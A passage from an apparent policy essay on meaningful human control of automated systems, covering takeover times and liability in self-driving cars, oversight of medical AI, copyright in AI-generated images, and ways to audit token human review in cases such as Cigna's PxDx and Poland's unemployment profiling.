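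| The user tampers with the car so that it drives itself somewhere it is not authorised to | No |
| The car makes a mistake just before the user takes over, and an offence results just afterwards | Yes, unless the user then drove less well than a careful and competent driver |

The rule on drunkenness makes sense because the user-in-charge may have to take over driving. A passenger in a vehicle authorised to travel without a user-in-charge does not have that task.

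Under the criminal liability part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user who claims immunity generally has to prove that the feature was engaged and that the time to take over had not run out. The car's records are the best evidence of both, but the user will rarely hold them. The government can require companies to share such information, and it should require them to share it with defendants. These provisions did not come into force when Parliament passed the Act, and Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full framework is expected by late 2027.

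### How far a car travels during a takeover

At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a car covers 240 metres in eight seconds. If the driver needs eight seconds to take over, the car must detect 240 metres in advance that the driver will be needed, or be able to operate safely until the driver takes over.

Eight seconds is a realistic figure. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They define the takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking, and the time budget as how long the car allows. Experimenters have recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. From these experiments, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds on top. The total is 8.65 seconds, in which the car travels about 260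 metres at this speed.

The buffer is so large because touching the brake is only the start of controlling the car. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) points out that a driver may notice an alert but have too little time to understand the situation, and may react quickly but clumsily.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Mean times in the literature range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and within studies a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second signals the driver to take over 200 metres before a stationary lorry. If full braking slows the car by 7 metres a second every second, it needs 64 metres to stop. A driver who brakes after 2.65 seconds has travelled 80 metres and stops 56 metres short of the lorry, while one who takes five seconds has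 only 50 metres left and hits it at about 50 km/h.

Giving every driver far more time would not fully solve the problem, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car instead predict how long the driver will need in current traffic and add a buffer. The British Act requires enough time for the user to prepare and take control, but doesn't set a number of seconds. The car must keep driving safely until that time ends and be able to deal with a lack of response. Anyone who might legally be in charge must be able to perceive the demand, with particular regard to people with disabilities, which is a better standard than one based on the average driver. The government's draft safety principles, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), leave the handover to other parts of the framework.

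Data from real roads suggest that the danger often peaks after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 takeovers in which a car with driver assistance was closing in on the vehicle ahead. They calculated how soon the two would collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, this time fell lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

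These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and across the wider dataset most of those who braked or steered began before the system disengaged. Brakes also take time to work, so the narrowing gap does not prove that the drivers reacted badly. But it shows why the moment of handover is a poor point at which to divide responsibility. A driver who takes over one second before a crash may face a danger that no one could remove in that time. The British Act addresses this by extending the user's immunity to the later effects of what the car did.

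It is fair to hold a driver responsible for a crash after a handover if a careful driver in the same position would have had time to understand the scene and prevent the crash. Responsibility is harder to judge in cars that need constant supervision, because there may be no handover. The driver's fault, if any, is usually that they stopped watching some time before the crash, and the car's design may have encouraged that.

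### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida. Its Autopilot system steered and controlled the speed but required him to supervise it. He pressed the accelerator, raising the speed to 62 miles per hour on a road where Autopilot's limit was 45, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

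McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving safely, and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away had he looked up. At his speed, he would have covered that distance in about 11 seconds. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert only 1.65 seconds before the crash, less time than a driver takes on average to regain control. He was at fault for looking down, but could hardly be blamed for reacting too slowly to the alert.

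Tesla argued that McGee was the only substantial cause of the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected this argument in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), because an injury can have several legal causes. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet the car allowed it on the two-lane road where McGee crashed. In three months, the car had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot.

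Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn of the danger of driving without looking, because that danger was obvious. The court thought the relevant danger was relying on a system called Autopilot to avoid a collision. A jury had to consider whether that danger was obvious, given what Tesla and its chief executive had said about the system's abilities.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The victims had sued McGee separately and settled (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict because the evidence "more than supports" it (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026).

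Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the company in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). According to the brief, the victims said the car should have had three more safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these were not standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers did not expect them, and that the braking system might have stopped the car for nonexistent hazards. It fears that companies will leave out safety features if including one makes them liable for not including more. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M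 Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

The Chamber's argument is reasonable for the braking system, which involved a real trade-off, but weaker for the other two safeguards. General Motors had been selling a system that used a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways since 2017. Tesla already had the strikeout records, so it did not need new technology to learn that this driver was ignoring its warnings.

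Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. A driver who clicks through a warning has had a chance to read it, but Benavides Leon, who was standing at the roadside, had no such chance. If the duty of care exists to protect people like her, a driver should pay for failing to supervise, but his failure is a poor reason to excuse a company that could foresee it and make it less likely.

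### Doctors, patients and software

A doctor's duty depends on the standards of the profession. Since *Bolam* (1957), English courts have asked whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what the defendant did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this professional opinion must withstand logical analysis. If most radiologists came to approve a program's findings without looking at the scans, *Bolam* alone might protect them, but under *Bolitho* a court could still ask whether the practice makes sense. The standard may also change so that a doctor is one day negligent for ignoring a program that every competent colleague uses.

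Informed consent law also gives patients control. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman about the risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it. Many people would probably want to know that no doctor had looked at their scan, though the test does not require doctors to tell patients about every program a hospital uses.

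American regulators use the doctor's control to decide which software they need to examine. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The agency expects developers to explain which patients the software is for, what data it uses, and how they developed and tested it. The agency also eased its position on software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

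The independent-review test is based on the idea that a doctor who can check a recommendation can protect the patient, so the state need not check the software first. This works for a program that recommends a lower dose because of a kidney test, since the doctor can look at the kidney result and the dosing guideline. It works less well when the recommendation is based on a pattern across hundreds of measurements that no doctor could assess. The test also requires only that the doctor *can* review the basis, and a busy doctor may not do so. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exclusion, however well it explains its results.

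California protects patients at a different point, when an insurer decides whether to pay. Since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

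The rule specifies who must decide and what they must consider, so it is much more precise than a requirement of "meaningful" review. However, it sets no minimum review time, and reviewers have reportedly spent only seconds on some denials. It focuses mainly on decisions that reduce care, since a mistaken refusal may leave a patient untreated.

### A doctor reading flagged scans

Suppose a hospital uses a program to flag chest scans that may show cancer, and a radiologist reads the flagged scans and signs the reports. Human control should apply to the report, because treatment is based on it. The relevant principles are the patient's safety and right to decide about treatment, and they lead to criteria that an inspector could check.

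| Criterion | Reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist sees the full scan, earlier scans and the patient's history | The program may have missed an old scar that explains the shadow | Which files the radiologist opened |
| The radiologist knows which cancers and patients the program handles badly | A warning is useful only to someone who knows when to doubt it | Training records, and questions to the radiologist |
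| The radiologist can reject a flag or order another test without permission | Otherwise somebody else has the control | The options on the screen and the hospital's instructions |
| There is enough time for a competent reading | A signature alone does not protect the patient | The daily workload |
| The radiologist records a first impression before seeing the flag, at least in a sample of cases | This reveals whether the flag is replacing their judgment | The order of entries in the log |
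| The report states whether a doctor read the scan | The patient and the treating doctor may want a second opinion | The report itself |

These criteria protect only the patients whose scans the program flags. In an invented example, 60 of 10,000 scans show cancer, and the program flags 54 of the 60 along with 5% of the healthy scans. The radiologist reads the 551 flagged scans, but nobody reads the other 9,449, which include the remaining six cancers. Checking 500 of those unread scans at random would find, on average, about a third of one cancer.

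The radiologist therefore has no control over the missed cancers, however carefully they read. Whoever sets the program's threshold has that control. If a more sensitive setting finds 57 cancers but flags 12% of the healthy scans, the radiologist has to read 1,250 scans. At four minutes each, finding three more cancers takes about 46 more hours. Weighing those hours against three patients is a medical judgment, so a named doctor should make it and be answerable for it, rather than leaving it to the supplier's default setting.

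### When the machine does better alone

A competent human does not always make the result safer, although the criteria so far assume so. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, even though GPT-4 on its own scored about 92%. GPT-4 has long been out of date, and its successors are much stronger, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

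*Automated vehicles* cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Insurance data covering 25.3 million miles show 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

Waymo's figures compare its cars with human drivers. They are good evidence that the car does not need a human at the wheel all the time, but they do not show whether a supervisor would make it safer or more dangerous. Goh's experiment does compare the machine alone with doctors who use it, but on written cases, where somebody had already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which included more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support detected 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with 44% fewer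 readings. Both groups had human readers, so the trial supports using AI but does not show whether the doctor should be removed.

If the machine really is safer alone, there is a simple argument for removing the human supervisor. The duty of care exists to protect patients and road users, and a supervisor who makes the outcome worse harms them.

One reason to keep a person involved is that a program may be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. It may perform very well until the hospital replaces its scanner, then fail for every patient. But a team that compares the program's results with later diagnoses might notice the fault sooner than a doctor who approves one scan at a time.

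Doctors who use AI may also lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share of examinations without AI in which they found such growths fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed. Doctors who have to step in when the system fails need practice, but they can get it on cases whose outcome does not depend on them.

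A hospital can also keep human review but limit what the reviewer may change. Suppose a program alone misses 40 of every 1,000 cancers. Doctors who review its results catch 10 of those but wrongly dismiss 30 that it found, so the supervised program misses 60. If the doctors may add findings but not remove them, only 30 are missed, but more healthy people have unnecessary tests, which carry risks too. A hospital could measure both the missed cancers and the unnecessary tests, then decide which of the program's results a doctor may change alone and which require a second opinion.

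The need to hold someone responsible is a weaker reason to keep a human supervisor than people often suppose. The law can hold a company responsible for a machine that nobody is watching, as the British Act does. A nominal supervisor may even make it harder to hold the company responsible, because the company can blame a person who never had a realistic chance to prevent the harm. Where a machine has been shown to be safer alone, in the same setting and on the same kinds of case, the law should let it work alone and hold someone responsible who can afford to compensate victims.

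Consent limits this conclusion in medicine. A competent adult may refuse life-saving treatment, so presumably they may also choose a somewhat less accurate human reader, provided they know the difference in accuracy and a doctor is available. That choice mainly risks their own health. A commuter who would rather drive than let a safer car do it also endangers cyclists and pedestrians, who have not agreed to the risk, so the commuter's preference should count for less.

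## Copyright: control that makes a work someone's own

When someone makes a picture with an AI image generator, how much control they had over it determines whether they own the copyright, even though making the picture usually endangers no one. A copyright owner can stop others from copying the work, in the United States generally until 70 years after the author's death. If courts set the threshold for control too low, they restrict people who would otherwise have been free to use the picture.

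### Why control over expression is the test

The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights to promote progress in science and the arts. Copyright covers only *original* works, meaning those the author made independently and with at least a little creativity. In *Feist* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that hard work is no substitute for creativity and refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory.

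Copyright does not protect ideas. Anyone may paint a lighthouse in a storm, and a painter owns only their particular way of painting it, which lawyers call the *expression*. The Supreme Court has described an author as, generally, the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. Someone who supplies only a subject and a mood has contributed ideas, which anyone may use, so the test has to be who determined the expression.

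Authors need not do the manual work themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office's court brief *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites cases about human helpers. A man who assembled maps and told a printing firm in detail how to combine them could be the author of the result, because the printers changed nothing of substance. A woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of it, because she had only described what she wanted.

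An author must also be human. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register an image and named his software, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, noting that the Copyright Act measures the length of protection by the author's life and passes some rights to the author's widow or children, which makes no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Because Thaler had credited the machine alone, the ruling does not settle how much control a human user needs.

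### What the Copyright Office accepts

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) would deny copyright protection where there is "insufficient human control over the expressive elements". The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control, at least with the technology then generally available.

The Office tested this by prompting a system for a picture of a cat in a robe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists what the system added without instruction, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, and an incongruous human hand. Another prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs. The user had supplied only the idea of such a jug, and the program generated the rest, including the shape, shade and eye colour, which varied among the twelve.

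In the Office's view, revising a prompt does not help because the user is only "re-rolling" the dice (report quoted in Sookman 2025, *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*). Each attempt gives the user more images to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them.

People can still get copyright by creatively selecting, arranging or modifying AI output. Kristina Kashtanova made the pictures for a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with the image generator Midjourney. The Copyright Office registered the text and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Likewise, a film can have copyright as a whole even if its AI-generated special effects cannot.

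Editing tools are harder to classify. The Copyright Office described a Midjourney feature that lets a user mark part of a picture and write a new prompt for it, for example to replace a meadow trail with a stream. The Office thought such tools could let the user control where individual elements go, so the result might qualify for copyright. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) welcomed this but objected that nobody can distinguish such editing from repeated prompting. The objection has some force, since the user writes prompts in both cases. But marking a region keeps the rest of the picture in place, so the user can build on earlier choices instead of starting again.

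That difference is already narrowing. The Office concedes in its brief that models released in early 2025 let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Someone who can tell such a model to move the lighthouse left and leave everything else alone has more control than someone who can only accept or reject whole images. The Office's conclusion about prompts therefore depends on how the tool works, and a drafter should not write it into law as a permanent rule.

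### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he had made with Midjourney. By his own account he entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time the program produced four images. He eventually accepted one, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

Allen's application for registration did not mention AI, but the Copyright Office knew from press coverage that he had used it. The Office was willing to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney had generated. Allen refused and sued. The offer was of little use to him because a right in the retouching would not let him stop anyone from copying the composition and figures that had won the prize.

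According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Allen compared his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera. In its January 2026 brief, the government replied that nothing in the record suggests his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. Both sides have asked the court to decide without a trial. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* mentioned no ruling as of August 2026.

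### Beijing and Prague

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court decided a similar question the other way. A man named Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman and posted it online. A blogger named Liu used the portrait, with its watermark removed, to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li was the author and awarded him 500 yuan and an apology.

The court treated the program as a tool, not an author, and looked at what Li had done with it. He had chosen the prompts and their order, set the technical parameters, and changed some of these after seeing the first results. The judges found that these choices reflected his aesthetic judgment and gave the picture personal expression. They also wanted to encourage people to create with new tools.

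The Beijing judges and the US Copyright Office may disagree partly because of the software. Stable Diffusion lets a user fix the random starting point of an image, so the same settings produce the same picture. The user can then change one setting and see its effect. This gives the user some control, much like adjusting a camera, although the program still draws every detail. The larger difference is that the judges counted choices about prompts and settings as expression, while the Office treats most such choices as ideas.

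In a later case, publicised in 2025, the same court refused to protect an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant because the claimant had no original records of making it and offered only a later reconstruction. A claimant in Beijing may therefore succeed on prompts alone, but has to prove how they used them.

The Office found that most countries agree on the need for human authorship, according to the law firm Reed Smith. In the EU, a work must reflect its author's free and creative choices. In October 2023, a Prague court refused protection to a man who had prompted an image of hands signing a contract. It held that no natural person had created the image, and his only proof that he had written the prompt was his own word. This is one lower court's decision on thin evidence, so it is a poor guide to what a European court would do with records as full as Li's.

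### Two makers

Suppose Marta wants a picture of a lighthouse. She writes 600 prompts, gets four images from each and picks one of the 2,400. Tom writes a single prompt for a harbour, then spends an evening repainting the boats by hand, adding two figures and changing the light from noon to dusk.

| | US Copyright Office | Beijing Internet Court |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | No copyright in the image | Probably copyright in the image, if her records show that she adjusted prompts and settings to suit her own taste |
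| Tom | Copyright in his changes, if they are creative enough, but not in the rest | Probably copyright in his changes; the rest is doubtful, because one prompt shows little personal choice |

The approaches differ mainly about Marta. Her final choice is a weak basis for a claim, because she could have identified her favourite among 2,400 images by answering twelve yes-or-no questions, and Tom made more decisions than that about a single boat. Her prompts are a stronger basis if each one responded to what was wrong with the last image. If she entered the same sentence 600 times and waited for an image she liked, even the Beijing judges would probably find little of her own expression in the result.

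### Don't photographers rely on luck too?

The law readily protects photographs, even though a street photographer cannot decide who walks into the frame and a phone sets focus and exposure automatically. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, arranged the costume and draperies, and chosen the light.

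The Office replies that the photographer owns only what reflects such decisions. In a later case about a photograph of a girl on her father's shoulders, the court held that copyright did not cover the pose, their clothes or the church behind them. The Copyright Alliance quotes the Office as saying that, where chance plays a part, what matters is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome".

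This answer works well for Sarony but less well for a tourist who points a phone at a cathedral. The tourist may make fewer decisions than Marta, but choosing where to stand and when to press the button directly fixes the frame. A fair rule would treat Marta the same way, protecting only the features of the image that her instructions fixed in detail. Images made with Midjourney in 2022 might have hardly any such features.

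Allen also relies on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The appeals court suggested that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder might slip, like the result and "adopt it as his". The copyist would not have controlled that slip in any ordinary sense. The Office answers that the slip still came from the copyist's own hand, whereas Allen wants to adopt something that a machine made.

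The distinction is sound, but it shows that control is not quite the whole test, because copyright also depends on where the expression came from. Control is the best evidence of this when a person uses a machine to produce the picture, and it matters less when the person makes the picture by hand.

### Effort and selection

Allen's 624 prompts show effort, but under *Feist* effort does not earn copyright. A collector who asks a painter for six revisions does not become the author of the painting. The government goes further and treats the number of prompts as evidence against Allen, arguing that someone in control would not need hundreds of attempts.

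Making many attempts does not by itself show that someone had little control. A novelist may write a first page 50 times because she is controlling it closely. It would help to know whether Allen's later prompts brought the images steadily closer to what he wanted. The Copyright Office could not check, because he declined to disclose the prompts, saying that this could be like explaining a magic trick. Anyone who claims a right based on control should expect to have to show how they exercised it.

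### Authorship through the creator's reasons

*What Makes Creation Human?*, which applies meaningful human control to generative AI, would judge Marta by neither her effort nor her final choice. It asks whether her reasons shaped the development of the work. The usual idea of tracking, that a system should respond to human reasons, seems to assume that people know their reasons beforehand. Artists often discover theirs along the way. The paper therefore sets four conditions:

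- the creator's reasons can form and change during the work
- the creator evaluates those changes rather than just drifting with the system's suggestions
- the changes make a difference to what happens next
- the creator can reject the system's default direction and start one that it did not offer

Somebody must also understand what the AI contributed and be able to answer for the key choices.

At prompt 200, Marta might see an image without a lighthouse keeper, realise that the empty tower is sadder, and spend the next 400 prompts making the scene lonelier. She meets the conditions if the images change as she directs, but not if the program keeps producing the same glossy sunset until she settles for it, even if she writes just as many prompts.

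Under the paper's third condition, a reason counts only if it changed something during the work, which rules out reasons invented afterwards. The paper accepts that a creator may only be able to say that "something is wrong here", as long as that judgment shows in what she rejects and revises. Saved versions and discarded images could be evidence of this.

This is a better account of artistic credit than counting prompts or brushstrokes, but it would be a difficult test for ownership. The US Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and cannot reconstruct how each applicant's thinking developed. The test may also give ownership to people whom copyright deliberately excludes. An art director whose reasons guide a painter at every stage could meet all four conditions while contributing only ideas. The paper says that it offers no legal judgment of copyright, and a court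 would best use its conditions as a guide to what evidence to look for.

### Control that creates and control that protects

If an official rewrites a program's draft of a deportation letter in elegant prose, the new wording is probably original enough for copyright. But it doesn't help the migrant if the official never checked whether the file belonged to the right person.

Human control can prevent harm without creating authorship. A radiologist who sees that a program has mistaken an old scar for a tumour and clicks "reject" may spare the patient an operation, but the click contains no expression that anyone could own. Choosing among outputs counted for little in Marta's case, but it can also be an excellent safeguard. A pharmacist who picks the one safe dose from four that a program suggests may save a life without authoring anything.

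The timing of human control also matters less for authorship than for a safeguard, since Tom could gain copyright by repainting the harbour a year after the program generated it.

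## Checking whether control was meaningful in practice

Tom can prove his part in the harbour picture by showing what it looked like before he repainted it. Someone who approves a program's recommendation leaves no such evidence, because the result is the same whether they studied the file or approved it without reading it. An auditor or a court therefore has to examine the conditions reviewers worked in and find out what they would have done with a bad recommendation.

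### Signs of token involvement

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regulates data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, enough independence to override the system when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", such as wanting the decisions to be fair.

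An auditor can find out what the employer rewards, but cannot observe intentions. The auditor should also check time and competence separately, because a reviewer may have every permission and document but only a few seconds to use them, or may not know what a score means.

| What to check | Sign that the involvement is token | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Managers forbid or discourage overrides | Instructions, emails and what happened after past overrides |
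| Information | Reviewers see a score but not the file | The reviewer's screen, and logs of which documents they opened |
| Time | Reviewers have less time than a competent person needs | Workloads, timestamps and a timed trial with real files |
| Competence | Reviewers cannot explain the output or say when the system fails | Training records and interviews |
| Incentives | Targets reward speed, or only disagreement creates extra work | Scorecards, bonus rules and the override form |
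| Record of disagreement | Nobody ever disagrees, or nobody records why | The log of overrides, with reasons and later outcomes |

Reviewers can exercise control without recording it, but an organisation with no record of disagreement will struggle to prove that its reviewers ever used their power.

Human involvement can be token if it fails even one check. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and generated debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but management rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. An audit of only the staff's authority and competence would have missed these problems.

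Much of this evidence exists only if the organisation records it. The EU's draft standard on human oversight also covers logging, and Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies aimed to complete their delayed drafts by the end of 2026. Until the standard is finished, an organisation should at least record when a reviewer opened each document, what they decided and why, and whether anyone later found the decision wrong.

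### Seconds per case

Time is the easiest condition to measure. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for that diagnosis. The news organisation ProPublica, which saw internal records, reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

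Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled. Cigna called it "incorrect" that doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

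Appeals were unlikely to reveal many mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had revealed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified.

Other patients sued Cigna in California. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide because they used the program. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that the plans' wording rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm and having a medical director merely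 push the button. It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

In their statement in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients complain of denials "without meaningful medical review". The judge did not need to rely on the word "meaningful", because the plan specified who had to make the decision.

At this stage, the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so the order is not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that they were still questioning witnesses in August 2026 and that a trial was scheduled for November 2027.

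Three of the patients could not challenge the use of PxDx. A Cigna medical officer said that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that there were no such letters for these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of the program, but had no evidence. A law that requires human review should therefore also require organisations to tell people when a program has assessed their case.

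The best-known figure about military targeting rests on weaker evidence. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to identify people to kill in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). One source said that reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp" early in the war, and described normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (Longreads, 2024).

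The test under the principle of distinction is whether a person is a lawful target. In 20 seconds, a reviewer may be able to check whether the person is a man, but could hardly settle that question, let alone judge the likely harm to other people in the building.

The Israeli military disputes what the system was for. In a reply quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of "confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". If this is right, somebody else may have made the legally important decision later, and an investigator would need to know how long that person took. A complete log of approvals might settle the matter in a way that one person's recollection cannot.

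Timing can show that control was missing, but not that it was present. A doctor cannot assess a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, but one who keeps them open for ten minutes may not be reading them.

### Poland's override rate

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third were in the third profile, which in practice offered most of them nothing. The counsellors who interviewed unemployed people could change their profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that counsellors did so in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done it at least once.

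Working conditions may explain why the rate was so low. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions if somebody later questioned their decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

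The override rate also did not capture most of the counsellors' influence. Counsellors entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions, and the unemployed person could not see the list of permitted answers. One question asked what made it difficult to take up work, but homelessness was not among the 22 options. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person, while others made sure that a homeless person was put in the third profile whatever the score. The counsellors therefore had a good deal of power over the result, but this did little to protect the people they interviewed, who could not correct the answers or appeal against the profile.

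Practice also varied between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer's output was effectively final in many areas, but in others it was only part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) traces such oversight to policy, organisational, professional and technological factors. An auditor should therefore check each office, because a national average can hide an office where no one dares to disagree with the computer.

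In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system these figures describe because parliament had not set out in law which data the system could use. The government decided to scrap it by December 2019.

### How well reviewers catch errors

More recent evidence comes from a 2025 experimental study by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. According to the EDPS's summary, 1,400 professionals made recruitment or lending decisions, some with an AI system's recommendations and others without. The researchers used two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias.

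The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. An employer that relies on its staff to correct a biased program therefore needs evidence that they do so. The study tested for bias rather than factual mistakes, and a reviewer would probably notice a wrong name more easily than a slight preference for men.

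Expertise does not reliably protect reviewers from AI mistakes. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced their accuracy, and even experienced radiologists were susceptible. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy when they came with easily understood explanations. An explanation may therefore satisfy an auditor who checks whether the reviewer had information, yet make the reviewer more likely to accept a mistake.

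In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) drew on earlier research to argue much more broadly that people generally cannot provide the protection that any of the oversight policies he surveyed is meant to ensure. The survey covered 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining the word precisely.

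Some of his evidence concerns reviewers who accept too much. Police in London judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Other reviewers reject the wrong things. American judges often overrode programs' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they typically made the outcome worse when they departed from the programs' advice. So a reviewer may disagree often and still fail to correct a program's mistakes.

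Green's evidence is several years old and mostly concerns risk scores and similar tools, so it is weak evidence of how well people can check today's much more capable systems. It also includes a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child welfare agency overrode many of their program's errors. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than his, that nobody should assume reviewers are effective without testing them in the setting where they work.

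### Planted errors and blind review

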